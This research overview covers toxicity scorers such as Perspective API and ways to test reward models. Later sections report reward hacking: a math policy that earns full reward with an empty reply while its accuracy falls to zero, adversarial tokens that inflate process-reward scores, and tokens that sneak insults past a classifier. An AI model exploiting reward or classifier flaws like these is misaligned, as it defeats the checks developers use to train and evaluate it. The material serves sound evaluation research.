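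A score that often misjudges single tweets can still reveal a trend if its errors stay the same over time. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) applied a classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues also list this paper among those that used the toxicity score to measure a different concept. If politicians had switched from veiled contempt to open swearing, the score would have risen without a change in incivility.

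Evidence from a different instrument makes it more likely that the increase is real. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the incivility of about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries from 0 to 3, and validated the ratings against human coding. The share of tweets with any incivility (rated 1 or higher) rose from 17.9% in 2017 to 23.5% in 2021–2022, an increase of about 31%. The share with severe incivility (2 or higher) more than doubled, from 2.7% to 5.8%. The increase was therefore much larger for severe incivility, and Perspective does not measure severity.

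### Probability and severity

Perspective's score "indicates how likely it is that a reader would perceive" the attribute in a comment, according to documentation that a user quotes in a GitHub question about another scorer. Neither the score nor the training labels record how strongly readers object.

Suppose a shop's chatbot could give a customer either of two replies, and readers rate each one from 0 to 3. Nine in ten readers find "That is a silly question" mildly rude and rate it 1. Most readers find "We have your home address, so please be patient" harmless, but three in ten see a threat and rate it 3. All the other ratings are 0.

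| Reply | Share of readers who object | Average severity | Reward (one minus toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is a silly question" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "We have your home address, so please be patient" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The two replies have the same average severity, but the second is much worse for those who notice the threat. Yet a perfectly accurate Perspective-style score gives the threat a reward 0.6 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the threat over the mild insult by $e^6$, or about 400. Training on such a score tends to replace rudeness that everyone recognises with abuse that few do.

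Perspective also had a "severe toxicity" score, but this too was a probability, an estimate of how likely a reader was to find a comment severely toxic. Another text classifier, from Google Cloud, can return separate numbers for its confidence and for severity in each category, according to its documentation.

The word "probability" is ambiguous here. A score of 0.5 could mean that half of all readers would object, or that the scorer is uncertain whether nearly everyone or nearly no one would. Guidance for users of the service, in a copy hosted by Modsys, mixes these meanings. It explains a score of 0.9 as nine people in ten finding the comment toxic, but describes the model as uncertain about comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7. The designer may want a different reply if half of readers object to it, but needs more labels if the scorer is uncertain.

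### Calibration to an even split

Jigsaw presents the scores as calibrated probabilities, while Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. They disagree mostly about which population the probabilities describe. The scores are calibrated for the set Jigsaw normalised them to, in which half the examples are toxic. Hardly any real population has that mix, so the scores are miscalibrated almost everywhere else.

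If we know the share $b$ of toxic texts in a population, we can convert a score $s$ into the probability $P$ that a text with that score is toxic:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 2.33. If 1% of texts are toxic, we multiply by 1/99 and get odds of 0.0236, or a probability of about 2.3%.

| Score | If 50% of texts are toxic | If 8% are toxic | If 1% are toxic |
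|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 50% |

When 1% of texts are toxic, a text must score 0.99 to be as likely toxic as not. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often turned the score into a yes-or-no label using an improvised threshold, such as 0.7, and that many didn't report which threshold they used.

The formula assumes that toxic and non-toxic texts in the new population score like their counterparts in Jigsaw's set. That may be roughly right for comments on another news site. The assumption fails for a policy trained to lower the score, because the toxic replies the policy still produces after training are the ones with low scores.

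The effect of an even split between toxic and non-toxic texts depends on the reward's formula. If the reward is the log-odds, moving from an even split to 1% toxic shifts every text's reward by the same 4.6, so the differences between rewards stay the same, and so does the best policy. If the reward is one minus the score, the split greatly changes those differences. Lowering a reply's score from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this reward by 0.40, but when 1% of texts are toxic, the probability of toxicity falls only from 1% to 0.11%, a gain of 0.009. The reward overstates the improvement by a factor of about 45, so at a given $\beta$ the policy moves further from the starting model than the actual risk justifies.

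The adjustment also doesn't support the guidance about nine people in ten. Even if 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 have the label "toxic" by majority vote, each majority could be narrow, with only six readers in ten objecting. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend that any successor return a score that reflects how much annotators agree.

### Retraining without notice

A scorer that changes is hard to use as a standard, even if every change improves it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, did not let users choose an earlier version, and warned that it could not announce every update.

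Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers have a language model complete the prompts, then score the completions with Perspective.

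When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

The new version seems to have been better, judging by the prompts whose scores changed most. Scores fell from 0.87 to 0.01 for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and from 0.84 to 0.11 for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that". Scores for several prompts with unusual or misspelt obscenities rose from about 0.2 or below to well above 0.5. The old scores on such texts were wrong, but they remained in a dataset that researchers kept using as a benchmark.

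Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was less than six months old. HELM adds new models over time, and each model's toxicity score dated from when it joined. Rescoring changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

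The most worrying result for detoxification research concerns UDDIA, a method that had appeared only a few months earlier. The usual test takes the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it over all prompts. UDDIA's average fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text because the scorer had changed. Researchers often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers instead of rescoring the outputs, so a new method that wrote the same text as an old one could appear to beat it by almost 10 percentage points.

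Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all old outputs with the same version of Perspective as the new ones, and to treat outputs that haven't been released as not comparable. Researchers won't be able to rescore anything with Perspective once it closes. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with the date and time of each query because the service provides no version number. The archive provides a fixed baseline for those texts, but it can't be used to score a new model's output.

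### One tool for filtering, labelling and grading

Perspective's errors become harder to detect when developers and researchers use it at several stages. Hartmann and colleagues describe one such sequence. Developers remove text that Perspective flags before training a language model, other researchers train classifiers or detoxification methods on Perspective's labels, and researchers then use Perspective to grade the resulting models.

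Suppose a collection contains no toxic text, and 10% of it is in a dialect that the scorer often misclassifies. The scorer wrongly flags 30% of the texts in this dialect and 5% of the others, or 7.5% overall. Removing the flagged texts lowers the dialect's share from 10% to 7.6%. If a language model learned to reproduce the remaining text exactly, the scorer would flag none of its output. Measured toxicity would fall from 7.5% to zero, although there was never any toxicity to remove. The model would only write less of the dialect, and a narrower range of it.

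The same thing can happen when Perspective both supplies the reward and measures the improvement. Checking whether people also find the outputs less toxic requires human ratings.

Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on tracing how papers used the tool. They haven't measured how much this circularity distorts published results, and the size of the distortion probably varies widely. Using a grader from a different organisation doesn't always avoid the problem, because many toxicity classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data and may share Perspective's mistakes.

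### Replacing Perspective

Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. According to Perspective API's closure notice, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Researchers kept using the service after the announcement. In May, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) published an analysis that used it to score posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

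Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download and keep its weights, which solves the problems of closed access and unannounced retraining. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. It covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Joh and colleagues rejected both tools because neither measures severity.

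Researchers have also misused Detoxify in some of the same ways as Perspective. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) quotes Perspective's definition, concludes from it that a toxicity classifier should detect political incivility, and counts American legislators' posts as uncivil if Detoxify scores them above 0.82. Only 0.8% of the Twitter posts scored that high. Törnberg and Chueri found severe incivility in 2.7% to 5.8% of tweets and some incivility in about 22%. The politicians and periods differ, but a gap this large suggests that the studies measured different things and called them both incivility.

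Hanley and Durumeric (2025) released another open detector, which outperforms Perspective on the test portion of Civil Comments. The test labels came from Jigsaw's annotation scheme, so the result is good for someone who wants a replacement that behaves like Perspective, but it is little evidence that the new detector measures toxicity better.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but its thirteen categories are fixed, so a designer can't adapt them to a different definition of toxicity. The model's name always points to the latest version, so OpenAI can change the model behind it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this recreates the dependence that caused trouble with Perspective.

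Hartmann and colleagues caution against inferring from the published record that such competitors have fewer faults. Jigsaw released model cards, training data and its own evaluations of bias, so outsiders could document Perspective's failures in unusual detail. No comparable evidence exists for closed competitors. In direct comparisons, Perspective has sometimes outperformed other scorers. In one study of real-world hate speech, it performed very poorly, yet still better than the academic models.

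Open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, leave the definition of toxicity to whoever writes the policy in their prompt. Changing one sentence of that policy can change the scores as much as retraining the model. Hartmann and colleagues note that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models, and found no available classifier that has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures.

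**General language models given instructions** offer the same flexibility. Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, in *Critical Perspectives*, built a benchmark of toxic language that existing tools tended to miss, and compared Perspective with GPT-3, now a very old model, using simple prompts. Perspective showed serious weaknesses in several categories. Cheruvu and colleagues' yes-or-no method also beat Perspective. But they counted various kinds of harmful language as toxic instead of adopting a single definition, so part of their method's advantage may come from testing Perspective on things it was not built to detect.

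Li and colleagues tested toxicity scorers on texts that young people in China had found toxic. Newer language models did better than traditional methods, especially when given added information such as who had made the remark, but they also exaggerated risks. A policy trained on such scores learns to avoid whatever caused the false alarms that a moderator could have dismissed.

Törnberg and Chueri's study is a useful example for anyone choosing a replacement. They defined the concept they wanted to measure, used a scale with degrees of severity and compared the ratings with human coding. They used GPT-4.1, a closed model that its owner could withdraw, but the main findings held when they repeated the analysis with an open classifier calibrated on human-coded tweets. A reward designer could similarly fix the version of an open-weight model, publish the exact instructions and check the scores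 against human ratings of the policy's own outputs.

To save money, a designer may have a large model label some texts and then train a small scorer on the labels, which is called distillation. A study on Jigsaw's list of published research found hidden performance losses in models distilled this way, especially bias related to identity. A small scorer therefore needs its own tests on sentences like the one about the film festival, even if the large model passed them.

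## Searching reward models for what they score highest and lowest

The validation studies of Perspective API used texts that people had written or chosen, but a policy can write anything. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, so another way to test a reward model is to search for those texts directly. This takes many queries but no training run.

### Every possible one-token reply

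Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models give the higher score to the reply people prefer, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. All ten score the overall quality of a reply, not its toxicity.

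They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, program code and emoji. Because the search is exhaustive, it can't miss a one-token reply with an unexpectedly high or low score.

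Models trained for the same purpose gave very different rankings, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's 2-billion-parameter model gave many of its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and many of its lowest to slurs and words for rape and murder. The same developer's 3-billion-parameter model scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Policies trained against these two models would therefore have different errors to exploit.

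The models also gave their lowest scores to words for groups of people. The smaller model scored "blacks" about the same as "killers", and in the larger one, only a piece of code scored lower than "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible, because identity words are over-represented in the replies that annotators reject. Toxicity classifiers such as early versions of Perspective acquired a similar bias from their training data.

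A low score alone is weak evidence of bias, because a plural noun for a group of people is an odd answer to the question. Christian and colleagues compared the models with EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. Among more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers aren't a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

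Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the volunteers. Ignoring ties, that means two models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs, and a model and the volunteers on about 65%.

Common words tended to score higher, and the effect was statistically significant in all ten models for questions about the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". But common English words also tend to be more positive. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for sentiment, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", though it rose to eight for "worst". The preference for common words is therefore less general than it first appears. Where it exists,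 it adds to the effect of the KL penalty, which already favours text that is likely under the starting model, and it may make a policy's writing more generic.

Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both, so changing the word did not simply reverse the ranking. A policy could learn from such scores that a non-committal answer is safe whatever the question.

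The wording also changed where scores were most sensitive to sentiment. In nine of the ten models, the score for "best" rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", the pattern reversed in only five models. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking raters which reply is better, and never which is worse, makes reward models less sensitive to differences between bad replies. That would be a drawback in harmlessness training, but they did not test this idea by training models on both kinds of question.

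### Longer replies

Reward models learn mostly from replies of a sentence or more, so even a sensible one-word answer is unusual input for them. An exhaustive search of longer replies is impossible, since three tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 can form about $1.7\times10^{16}$ sequences. Christian and colleagues instead used greedy coordinate gradient, a method first developed to find text that bypasses chatbots' safety training. It starts with a string of fixed length, such as "x x x", uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token swaps would change the score most, tries some of them, and repeats from the best result.

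This search covered only the 2-billion-parameter model. For the "greatest thing" question, the highest-scoring three-token reply was the word "LIFE" with asterisks and a full stop, which scored 9.4, about twice as much as the highest-scoring single token. When the search allowed more tokens and the prompt didn't ask for one word, the highest-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" was an ungrammatical string about authentic love that ended in "Cheers friend!" One of the highest-scoring answers to the question about the worst thing ever included the words "This famous response WINS!"

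Several of the one-token findings held for longer replies. For both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, strings of code scored badly and answers that stressed how subjective the matter is scored well. The word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring replies to both questions. A low score is right for the "worst" question, where the answer would be antisemitic, but low scores on both suggest that the model penalises the word itself, whatever the sentence means. Christian and colleagues did not formally test the framing effect on longer replies or compare those replies with human rankings.

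### Pairs that differ in one feature

A search finds extreme texts, but a policy may do more harm by exploiting a small advantage available in almost every reply. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such advantages for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to increase the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because GPT-4o's habits should affect both equally.

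Three people judged each pair. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the reply with more of the feature minus the score of the other, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the judges preferred the reply with more of it and 0 otherwise. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0] \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\,\big|$$

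Skew is how often the model gives the higher score to the reply with more of the feature. Miscalibration here means how often the model disagrees with the human majority, which is different from the calibration of a probability.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three language models used as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, giving higher scores to replies that people liked less.

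A high skew is not necessarily an error. The reward models scored the reply with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but their miscalibration was only 12.6% because people liked lists too. A model can also match people's skew and still disagree with them on many pairs. People chose the flattering reply about half the time, so a scorer whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them on about 50% of pairs, whatever its own skew. The reward models disagreed on 40.6%, which is not much better.

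The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train the reward models, annotators chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time. A model trained on comparisons can learn to follow such patterns as rules. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the preferred replies are longer, so a model could reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. The paper proves that ordinary reward-model training can't always distinguish a feature that causes people's preferences from one that merely accompanies them.

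To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, added the feature to the reply people had rejected, and kept the other as the preferred reply. After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

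| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the models had not favored flattery or lists more than people did. With only 100 pairs per feature, changes this small could also be due to chance. The method works best when the designer has already checked that the model favors the feature too much, because the new pairs always train it to favor the feature less.

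### From edits to search to training

The same reward model can pass one kind of test and fail another. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied three tests of increasing pressure to process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families. These models score each step of a mathematical solution.

In the first tests, rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered the average score by 0.78 for the Qwen model but by only 0.15 for the Skywork model.

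The next test used a gradient search to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems that the search had not used, the tokens raised the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.31 to 0.92. They had little effect on Skywork's larger model, and the average from Qwen's model fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25. These averages cover only eight solutions, but the difference between the models is large.

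Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on competition problems, once with Skywork's smaller model as the reward and once with the Qwen model. With the Skywork model, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, they reworded the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The starting model's average was 0.25, so about 43% of the gain depended on the wording.

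In training against the Qwen reward model, which had resisted the search, the policy's reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model penalizes wrong steps, and this reply has none. The search could not have found this reply because it added tokens to flawed solutions rather than replacing them. A reward model can pass a search and still fail in training if the policy can produce outputs that the search couldn't.

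The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were hard, so it had little chance of earning the reward with correct solutions. A stronger policy might have exploited the reward less. Even so, one would expect a similar result from a toxicity reward, which also penalises faults and gives full marks to a reply with no content.

### Removing or replacing the prompt

A reward model can penalise an off-topic reply only if its score depends on the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by having reward models for mathematics choose the best of several solutions when given the right question, no question or a question from another problem. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among 8.

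| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the question deleted, the reward models kept about 70% to 93% of the benefit of selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. That is plausible, but solutions often restate the numbers and the goal, so deleting the question may remove little information. All the candidates were also attempts at the same problem, so the models never compared a solution with an off-topic reply.

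Supplying the wrong question hurt selection more, and with the Llama models the results were slightly worse than with no selection. The scores therefore depend on the prompt when it conflicts with the solution, but they may depend more on matching details than on answering the question. Tiwari and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a question lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork, while substituting an unrelated question lowered it by only 0.32 and 0.20. They write that Skywork reliably detects unrelated questions and Qwen mostly doesn't, but these averages don't support that, so it is unclear which model is better at this.

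General preference models do much better on this kind of test. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each reply under its own prompt and under four random others. In six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the reply's own prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The wrong prompts lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. With the same generic sentence in place of every reply, the original prompt gave the highest score only about 20% of the time, so the result wasn't due to some prompts raising the score of any reply.

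The penalty was smaller, at 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, when the wrong prompt asked for something related. Leaving out the token that marks the end of a reply also reduced the penalty for random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use such a token. A designer who made this formatting mistake could lose much of the protection against off-topic replies without seeing an error message.

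These results suggest that adding a general preference model to a toxicity reward would discourage the reply about tulips. It might do less to discourage "Thank you for your message. We value your feedback," which fits almost any complaint. Swapping prompts can't expose such a reply, because it doesn't clearly mismatch any of them. The designer has to compare its score with the score of a reply that answers the question.

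### Running the search on a toxicity classifier

Most toxicity classifiers receive only the reply, so changing the prompt does not affect the score, and the designer cannot test each token as an answer to a question. Instead, the designer can add each token to a fixed reply. Two replies are enough to start with: "Your refund will arrive on Friday." and "You are an idiot."

The RoBERTa classifier in Hugging Face's guide has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so this requires scoring about 100,000 short texts, which takes minutes on one graphics card. For each text, the designer records how much the added token changed the log-odds of "non-toxic" rather than its probability, because the probability barely changes when it is already near 1.

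The tokens that most improve the score of the insult "You are an idiot" are ones a policy could add to get an insult past the classifier. No single token makes that sentence acceptable, so any large improvement is an error. The tokens that most lower the score of the refund reply should be slurs, obscenities and threats. If "late", "complaint" or "gay" is among them, the classifier is penalising a subject rather than an attitude. Comparing "gay" with "straight", or "Muslim" with "Christian", helps separate identity bias from the effect of adding any stray word to a finished sentence.

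Testing single tokens can't show how a phrase such as "have a lovely day" affects the score. To test phrases, the designer can use the gradient search or, more realistically, collect phrases that the starting model often writes and add each one to the same two replies.

Pairs that differ in one feature also work, but they need a different scoring rule. If a specific reply about the refund and a vague one are equally polite, most people will call them equally toxic, while the classifier will nearly always score one slightly higher. Counting disagreements would make every tiny difference look like an error. The average difference in log-odds is more informative because it measures how much vagueness raises the reward.

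Under a KL penalty, the best policy depends on how likely the starting model was to write each text as well as on the text's score, so the texts with the most extreme scores are not necessarily the most dangerous. Ranking texts by $r/\beta$ plus the logarithm of that starting probability is more useful, and it puts random strings far down the list. But with log-odds as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, an off-topic pleasantry that the starting model writes 1% of the time will make up 60% of the best policy's replies if it scores just 0.5 higher than the others.

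## Experiments that reduce a toxicity score, and what human raters found

Training a language model against a toxicity score nearly always lowers the score. Far fewer experiments have tested whether people find the text less toxic and whether it still fits the prompt. Hugging Face tested neither in its runs, which were apparently scored with a Danish classifier.

### Three experiments with GPT-2

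Three well-documented experiments from 2022 and 2023 used versions of GPT-2, which continues a text and wasn't built for conversation. The models are now of historical interest only, but the experiments are still useful because toxicity was the only property in the reward.

Faal and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each of 4,000 test prompts, half of which were toxic, they generated 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Their main measure, the probability of toxicity, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. It fell from 0.70 to 0.04 on toxic prompts and from 0.23 to 0.005 on non-toxic prompts. The share of continuations that score 0.5 or more is much smaller. If every continuation had the same independent chance of reaching that score, 0.70 would correspond to about 5.8% of continuations and 0.04 to about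 0.2%.

Faal and colleagues used their own classifier for the reward and Perspective for the test scores, so the model wasn't tested with the same scorer it was trained on. But both scorers were trained on Jigsaw's annotations and may share some errors. The study used no human raters and didn't measure relevance. It did measure perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict the text. Perplexity stayed close to the starting model's value for prompts about gender and ethnicity, but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion. Perplexity is a poor substitute for relevance, since a fluent sentence can have low perplexity even if it is unrelated to the prompt.

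Their policy could change a lot. The software adjusted $\beta$ by up to 1% at a time to keep the KL distance from the starting model near 18, almost twice the distance Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policy for cheerful text. Over 20 tokens, a distance of 18 means that the tokens the policy chose were typically about 2.5 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model.

The published samples suggest that the trained policy drifted towards business language. GPT-2 had continued "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with an insult, while the trained policy continued it with "advisor, guiding the team, and responsible for the team's budget". Three of the five samples are about projects, budgets or growing a company. That is too few to establish a drift, but neither the toxicity score nor perplexity would reveal one.

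Without the KL penalty, the samples broke down into repeated fragments such as "cour cour cour". Three of these five samples mention a government or a report, so the policy may have first learned that official news language scores as non-toxic and later stopped writing sentences.

Wu and colleagues compared giving one reward for the whole reply with giving a reward after each sentence, using the second-largest GPT-2 model. They used Perspective both to compute the reward and to evaluate the results. For each prompt, they took the highest toxicity score among four continuations, then averaged these scores over all prompts and three training runs.

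| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Reward for the whole reply | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with sentence-level rewards. Since both rewards rank complete replies in the same order, the better result comes from faster learning, not a better definition of toxicity. Wu and colleagues reported no human ratings or measure of relevance for this task. Diversity, the share of unique word sequences in a text, hardly changed.

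The third experiment, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), again used Perspective as both reward and grader, but it also included human raters. *Quark* sorts the model's continuations by score into five equal groups and puts a special token in front of each text to mark its group. The model then learns, under a KL penalty, to imitate each group when given that group's token. To get non-toxic text, the user supplies the token for the best group.

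With Quark, the probability of toxicity, measured over 25 continuations, fell from 0.520 to 0.035. Perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 12.5, and the share of unique word pairs fell from 0.85 to 0.80. Raters then compared Quark's text with that of other models, and some of their answers expressed no preference.

| Compared with | Other model's probability of toxicity | Less toxic: Quark / other | More topical: Quark / other |
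|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.520 | 21% / 7% | 22% / 14% |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 12% / 12% | 20% / 16% |
| GPT-2 trained with proximal policy optimisation | 0.044 | 12% / 12% | 22% / 14% |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other model, but two of these comparisons are ties. The tie in the second row is surprising because Perspective's measure was ten times as high for the other model as for Quark. But that measure depends on the worst of 25 continuations. If raters compared single continuations, most pairs probably contained nothing toxic, which could explain the tie.

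Raters found Quark more topical than the original GPT-2, and equally topical on a separate set of story prompts. This is evidence that a toxicity reward doesn't always push a model off topic. However, raters judged which text was more "natural, relevant, and logical", so they could choose the more logical text even if it was less relevant.

Optimizing harder for the score did make the text worse. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best-scoring group, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115, the lowest of any of their models, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of unique word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of texts. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to toxicity or diversity, unlike in Faal and colleagues' experiment, probably because Quark learns by imitating text the model has already written.

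Lu and colleagues also used the method to make GPT-2 repeat itself less. They calculated the reward with a formula that counted repeated word sequences, so there was no learned classifier whose mistakes GPT-2 could exploit. Raters' average score rose from 1.96 to 2.77 for overall quality and from 2.55 to 3.20 for coherence, which included staying on the prompt's topic. A reward for one property can therefore improve others if the fault it removes was damaging them too.

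Newer papers still reprint results from this period, which can be misleading. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists the same figures for Quark and five older methods, but gives the original GPT-2 a maximum toxicity of 0.385 instead of the earlier 0.527. As a result, one method that scored slightly better than GPT-2 in 2022 now appears far more toxic than GPT-2. Changes to Perspective may explain part of the difference, but GPT-2's perplexity also differs, so the test settings probably changed too. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of texts without a separate reward model, has the lowest toxicity in the table and also the lowest diversity.

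### Rewriting toxic text without changing its meaning

In more recent work, the model often has to rewrite a toxic sentence politely. This makes relevance easier to measure, because software can compare the meaning of the output with that of the original by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how similar the two lists are.

Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human rewrites and then applied reinforcement learning with a toxicity reward and a KL penalty. The reward didn't measure meaning, but the similarity between English originals and rewrites still rose from 0.875 to 0.89 during reinforcement learning. The average non-toxicity score rose only from 0.796 to 0.808. The policy started from a model that already did the task and apparently didn't change much, so its rewrites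 were unlikely to lose the original meaning.

The competition's organisers graded the rewrites with a classifier of the same type as the reward model, possibly the same one. They also had crowdworkers judge 100 texts per language. The crowdworkers gave the system 0.89 in English, which placed it second, and 0.70 in Russian, which placed it seventh. Najafi and colleagues suggest adding similarity to the reward.

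*Text Detoxification*, from 2025, does this. For an original sentence $s$ and a rewrite $o$, the reward is

$$R(s,o) = \lambda\cdot\text{NonToxic}(o) + \text{Sim}(s,o)$$

where the first term is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, the second is the similarity of meaning, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. With $\lambda = 5$, suppose a faithful rewrite has a non-toxic probability of 0.98 and a similarity of 0.8, while a remark about the weather has 1.00 and 0.1. The rewrite earns 5.7 and the remark 5.1. Without the similarity term, the remark would win by 5.0 to 4.9.

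The best policy, with 8 billion parameters, produced non-toxic output for 96.0% of test sentences, compared with 86.1% for the same model trained only on human rewrites. Similarity was almost the same, at 82.4 for the policy and 83.1 for the other model. For both toxicity and meaning, the models that graded the output were different from those that supplied the reward. But no people judged the results. The policy also beat the human rewrites on the combined score, by 69.6 to 65.4. The metric may explain this lead more than the quality of the policy does, because a person who rephrases a sentence freely loses points for similarity even if the new sentence is better.

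Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 7 lowered the share of non-toxic outputs from 95.98% to 95.23%. The paper suggests that the reward classifier missed some subtle toxicity that the grader detected. That is plausible, but the difference is only 5 of 671 sentences and could easily be chance.

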